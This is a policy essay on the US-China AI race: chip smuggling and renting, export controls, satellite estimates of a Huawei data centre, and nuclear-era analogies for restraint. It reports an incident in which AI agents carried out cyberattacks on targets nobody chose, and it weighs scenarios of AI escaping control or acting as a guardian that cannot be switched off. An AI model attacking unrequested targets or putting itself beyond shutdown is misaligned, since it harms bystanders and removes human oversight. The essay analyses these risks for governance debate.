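*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images to study a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia that is probably one of the largest AI data centres in China. It estimates that the site has 81,000 H100-equivalents in operation. Colossus 2, a SpaceX data centre in Tennessee, has about 14 times as many.

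The lead in models is much narrower. Parekh (2026), in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, says it was three to six months until recently and is now stretching to nine. He thinks Chinese companies stayed so close by using Nvidia chips, some smuggled into China and others rented in data centres just outside it, and by training their own models on the outputs of American ones (a method called distillation).

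Strong models also take less compute than most outsiders had assumed. Kaplan (2026), the chief science officer of the American company Anthropic, reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Some of these were among the most capable models in the world at the time. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a typical training run achieves perhaps 40% of that. At that rate, the Huawei site could complete 10²⁶ operations in about 36 days.

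So China's shortage of chips does not stop it from training a model of that size, but it does limit how many such models Chinese companies can train, how many experiments they can run and how many copies of a finished model they can deploy. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, but calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research because researchers need it to find those algorithms.

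One state is far ahead in AI chips, but two lead in models, and no third country has a company close to theirs. AI in late 2026 therefore looks more like the early Cold War, when one of two rivals had a large material lead, than like a multipolar world.

AI differs from Cold War nuclear weapons in two important ways. Private companies rather than governments own the leading models, so Washington has to restrain its own companies before it can offer other states anything in return for their restraint. Washington also shares control of the chip supply with other governments. A Dutch company makes the most advanced machines for printing chips, a Taiwanese one makes Nvidia's chips, and South Korean ones make much of the memory. Their governments have mostly gone along with American export controls, but each could refuse.

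### The supply of chips

Washington has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but some chips have got through from the start. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. PBS News reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that he now believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips.

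Renting is probably the larger leak. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report based on the *South China Morning Post*, puts the foreign capacity that China can use remotely at about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. By Somala and Bye's figures, Huawei's total output in 2026 will be only about 750,000 H100-equivalents. A country that depends this much on rented chips is easier to restrain than one that owns them, because its suppliers can end the rental. According to Parekh, Washington and the American AI companies moved against smuggling, renting and distillation all at once in November 2026. If Chinese models now fall well behind, that will be good evidence that the supply mattered.

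Smuggling alone could hardly close the gap. AI chips need a special kind of fast memory, and Epoch AI, the research group behind both studies of Huawei, expects Nvidia to have about 11 times as much of it in 2028 as Chinese factories can supply to Huawei. Even if Huawei matched Nvidia's supply by smuggling in ten times what it gets domestically, it would produce only about 11% as much compute, because Nvidia will get about nine times as much computing out of each gigabyte.

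An American decision to sell chips could do far more for China. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that 3 million of these chips in 2026 would give China more compute than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. By November 2026 policy had reversed, and Washington tightened its controls just before Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). A president can relax most chip controls more easily than the nuclear sanctions that Congress wrote into law, so China has good reason to wait for the next relaxation.

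Better algorithms also weaken the control over AI that comes from controlling chips. A plutonium bomb still takes several kilograms of plutonium, about as much as in 1945, but the compute needed to reach a given level of AI capability keeps falling. The table illustrates this with an assumed fall of two-thirds a year, starting from a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today.

| Years from now | Operations needed for the same capability | H100s needed to finish in 100 days |
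|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 29,000 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 9,600 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3,200 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 1,100 |

A supplier could notice somebody buying 29,000 chips, but 1,100 would fit in an ordinary data centre, and a smuggler could deliver them in a few shipments. Chip controls may keep working if the danger lies in having the world's best model, because the best models will still need a lot of compute. However, the controls only delay a danger that comes from reaching a fixed capability, such as designing a dangerous virus.

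### Restraining or racing

Washington's opposition to new nuclear arsenals was credible because the United States had its own and gained little from anyone else's. In AI, it wants both to restrain others and to stay ahead, and when the two aims conflict it usually chooses to stay ahead.

In 2026 the American government showed that it can stop its own companies. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes how the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the release of a model at the government's request. Officially, the only framework is voluntary, and companies under it give the government early access to their strongest models. But the government was able to keep its leading company's best models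 off the market for almost three weeks, and any serious agreement with China would need that power.

The United States has so far not used this power to slow the race. On 29 September Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and self-police. At the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Xi's position is an easy one for a country that is behind, but it reverses the usual roles,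 as seen in 1987, when the United States wanted a strict ozone treaty and others resisted.

The United States also stayed out of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share warnings of serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits. China, Google and Meta did not sign either. So the Call includes some of the companies that build the strongest models, but neither of the governments that could make them comply. In that respect it resembles the Toronto Group before the United States joined.

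Even if Washington wanted restraint, it could not delay the most advanced AI by more than the length of its lead if China does not slow down too. Suppose the United States is nine months ahead and slows to half speed while China continues at full speed. The lead shrinks by half a month every month, so China catches up after 18 months, by which time American companies have done nine months' less work than they otherwise would have. If the United States slows to a quarter of full speed instead, China catches up after 12 months, and the delay is again nine months. The real limit may be somewhat longer, because Chinese companies learn partly from American models and so might slow down as well. But Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thinks it would take an extra year or two to greatly reduce the danger, and Washington probably can't get that much without China's cooperation.

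### Seeing a breach

Cottier and Bye estimated the Huawei site's capacity by counting the cooling units on its roofs, which indicate how much power the buildings can use. They combined this with estimates of Huawei's chip sales to work out how many chips were inside, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. Moving fans and a plume of water vapour suggested that buildings were in use. Satellite images can therefore show where a large data centre is and roughly how big it is, but not whether its chips are training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China is using its compute without rules that make sellers identify their customers.

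Inspectors could learn more under a proposal in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026). AI companies would regularly publish how they divide their compute between making models more capable, other research and serving customers, and independent auditors would check the figures. In the paper's example, a company cuts the share it spends on capabilities from 64% to 19%. Larsen and Dean accept that basic checks would fail once companies had a strong reason to cheat, but they think more thorough auditing could limit the error to about 6%, which would be very good by the standards of arms control. Outsiders would need detailed records of how a company uses its most valuable equipment, and neither Washington nor Beijing has agreed to let the other's inspectors see such records.

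It is also unclear what inspectors should measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan supports the search for such shared measures, but points out that pretraining loss does not reflect the second stage, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could stay within the limit and still make its model much more capable.

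Kaplan's figures for training compute also make secret work look easier. On the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called them bad news for treaties that rely on monitoring large computing clusters, because small, unmonitored clusters might soon be dangerous. Vladimir Nesov replied that the figures cover most of the year's Claude models and that the strongest may have used more. The correction is fair, but small clusters are still a concern if weaker models can do serious harm.

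### What Washington can offer, and what can leak

The United States can offer most countries chips, access to American data centres and models, and help in using them. China is harder to bargain with, because it wants chips most, and every chip it gets narrows the lead that gives Washington its leverage. Trade concessions avoid this problem, and BigGo Finance reports that the Shenzhen talks covered roughly $60 billion in tariff reductions. But the two governments already exchange these concessions for other things, such as farm purchases and rare minerals, and a limit on AI would have to compete with those.

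A leaked model is much easier to copy than a stolen warhead. Anyone who obtains the model's files can run as many copies as they have chips for. Several Chinese companies publish their models' files, and nobody can recall them after that.

Whether partial enforcement is enough depends on the danger. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) bases its main warning on an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That would be terrible but survivable, and a hegemon that prevented most such disasters would be worth having, as it was with nuclear weapons. But if a system could escape human control for good, a single failure in any country might let it do so, and preventing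 most failures would fall far short.

### Four proposals

**Trading access for compliance.** Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI policy, proposed in *Chips for Peace* (2024) that the United States and its allies form a club. Its members would regulate their own most advanced AI, share the benefits with countries that would otherwise miss out, and keep chips away from countries that might undercut these commitments. The name comes from Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 offer of civilian nuclear technology.

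For a country that has to import its chips, this is much like the bargain that held Taiwan back, and it would probably work. O'Keefe's version is also fairer than the NPT in one respect, since the leading states would have to regulate themselves. The best objection is that the club has little leverage over China, which has its own chips and models and could offer them to anyone the club refused. Gheorghe's theory of the nuclear market predicts this, because rival suppliers are hard to control. The club could also spread dangerous technology itself, as Atoms for Peace did when some of what it shared helped countries move closer to a bomb. It could reduce that risk by offering access to models over the internet instead of chips, since a supplier can cut off access but can't take back hardware.

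Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that no great power would let a rival build an AI that could dominate it. If one tried, others would sabotage the project, starting with spying and covert cyberattacks and, if those failed, bombing data centres. Knowing this, each state would hold back. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and also propose controls to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists.

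Like deterrence in the Cold War, threatening to attack a rival's AI data centres could work without a dominant power. But progress toward a dominant AI is harder to recognise than a nuclear attack. Suppose a government rates the harm from attacking, including the risk of war, at 30, and the harm from falling under the rival's power at 100. It should attack only if it thinks the rival's project has more than a 30% chance of success. Governments can't see each other's estimates, so each may misjudge how far it can safely go with its own project. The attack would also have to come in time. If a training run takes 36 days, spies have about a month to find it, understand it and persuade their leaders to risk a war. Even a timely attack on a data centre would destroy the chips but not the researchers or their methods.

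Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes a plan with three steps. Companies would first let outside evaluators work inside them with employee-like access, as some bank supervisors do. Companies in democratic countries would then agree, with their governments' help, on safety standards and limits to the pace of development. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei wants Washington to seek this coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls", and he calls a complete stop infeasible and undesirable. His company has already begun working with embedded evaluators.

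The logic is that a longer lead leaves more time to be careful, which agrees with the arithmetic above. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, makes the best objection by asking how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants. China might cooperate because it was losing, or it might race harder, steal more and prepare for sabotage. He also asks why anyone should assume that the United States would keep control of an AI that powerful, given Amodei's own warnings about losing control. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, adds that Amodei's company is currently winning the race and should not set its pace. That is a good reason for governments to write the rules, but a weaker objection to the plan, which asks for legislation.

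Under a joint American-Chinese arrangement, Washington and Beijing would limit their own most advanced AI and together stop others from exceeding the limits, much as the superpowers colluded over nuclear weapons. They made a small start in September 2026, when they agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of advanced AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). BigGo Finance reports that they agreed on "minimum guardrails" in Shenzhen, but *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) notes that big disputes over AI chips and export controls remain.

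Collusion worked in the nuclear case because the superpowers were mostly restraining other countries, while their own arsenals kept growing. In AI, the most dangerous projects are in the United States and China, so the useful part of a bargain would be limits on their own programs, which the superpowers postponed. China would also be accepting limits while it was behind, as the Soviet Union would have been under the Baruch plan. It would probably want chips or an end to export controls before accepting inspectors, while Washington would want inspectors first. But the first American-Soviet agreement to limit long-range weapons came in 1972, when the two sides were close to parity. If that is a better guide than the Baruch plan, an agreement may be easier to reach when Chinese models are a few months behind American ones than when they are several years behind.

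### How much carries over

Those who think the history carries over to AI and those who think it does not are each right about different countries. The doubters can point to the narrow lead in models, the falling cost of a given capability and a dominant power that mostly wants to race. The other side can point to a supply of chips that is, for now, easier to control than uranium was in the 1960s, and to a contest between two states when many people expected several.

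The record carries over quite well for countries other than the two leaders. They need foreign chips, and most would rather have American technology than defy Washington. The main weakness in American control over them is that China can offer an alternative. That control would be much stronger if Beijing cooperated, as Moscow did over nuclear weapons.

The record carries over to China much less well. Export controls can slow China down, and may do so substantially for the next few years, but they may not get it to hold back. American threats worked best on allies that depended on the United States for their safety, whereas China depends on it only for some of its chips. No American threat made the Soviet Union give up the bomb, and China is richer and more closely tied to the world economy than the Soviet Union was.

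The past record offers almost no precedent for restraining the United States itself, because American power never restrained America. The United States also has the most compute, so a dangerous AI is most likely to appear there first. The closest precedent is the trade ban in the ozone treaty, which would apply to American companies too if their government left the treaty. A similar ban on trade in chips might restrain most countries, but the United States and its allies make the best chips, so for now the ban would mostly hurt other countries.

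### Who could install an AI guardian

An AI guardian could be a human authority that uses AI to find and stop dangerous projects, or an AI system that does so on its own judgement and nobody can switch off. Supporters could argue that if a partial guardian will no longer work, the world needs a complete one.

Because the precedent fails, anyone who expected the world to muddle through with AI as it did with nuclear weapons, under the loose supervision of one strong state, should now be less confident. But a guardian needs the same conditions as a hegemon, and needs them more completely, because it has to detect and stop every breach, including the strongest state's. If nobody can detect a training run on 1,100 chips, a guardian can't either, unless its surveillance is much more intrusive than any hegemon's has been. Until someone explains how a guardian would supply a missing condition, the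 lack of that condition counts against a guardian as well as a hegemon.

AI might supply some of them. A capable enough system could search satellite images, shipping records and network traffic for hidden projects far more thoroughly than human analysts, and it could disable those projects without bombing them. This is the best argument that an AI guardian would succeed where the American atomic monopoly failed, since the United States could destroy cities with atomic bombs but could not use them to inspect laboratories in the Urals. But the same system could be used to rule everyone. The argument also assumes that the builders could make the system do what they intended, and the companies that would have to build it are still reporting agents that attack targets nobody chose.

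Somebody would also have to install the guardian, and there are few candidates. One state could do so if its lead grew large enough. A nine-month lead is too short today, but Amodei reports that AI has begun to speed up the building of its own successors. If that made the leader's research ten times faster while its rival's stayed the same, the leader would gain nine months on its rival every month. Within a year it might have a dominance that the United States never had in the 1940s. A company might gain that dominance before its own government did. A guardian created this way would be impartial only if the winner chose to make it so. Other states could also see it coming, and on the reasoning of Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang they should attack before it was ready, which could start the kind of war the guardian was meant to prevent.

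The other route is consent, which in practice means Washington and Beijing agreeing to build the guardian together. Supporters could argue that this takes only one agreement, made in a moment of fear, while a treaty has to survive every year afterwards. A treaty with a 5% chance of collapsing each year has only about a 21% chance of lasting 30 years. But governments bargain harder over a decision they know is permanent. As James Fearon argued in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998), the longer an agreement will last, the more it is worth holding out for better terms. Neither government could safely hand its security to a shared system without first checking the other's data centres, chips and code. Once they could do that, they could use the same inspectors to maintain an agreement that either could still leave.
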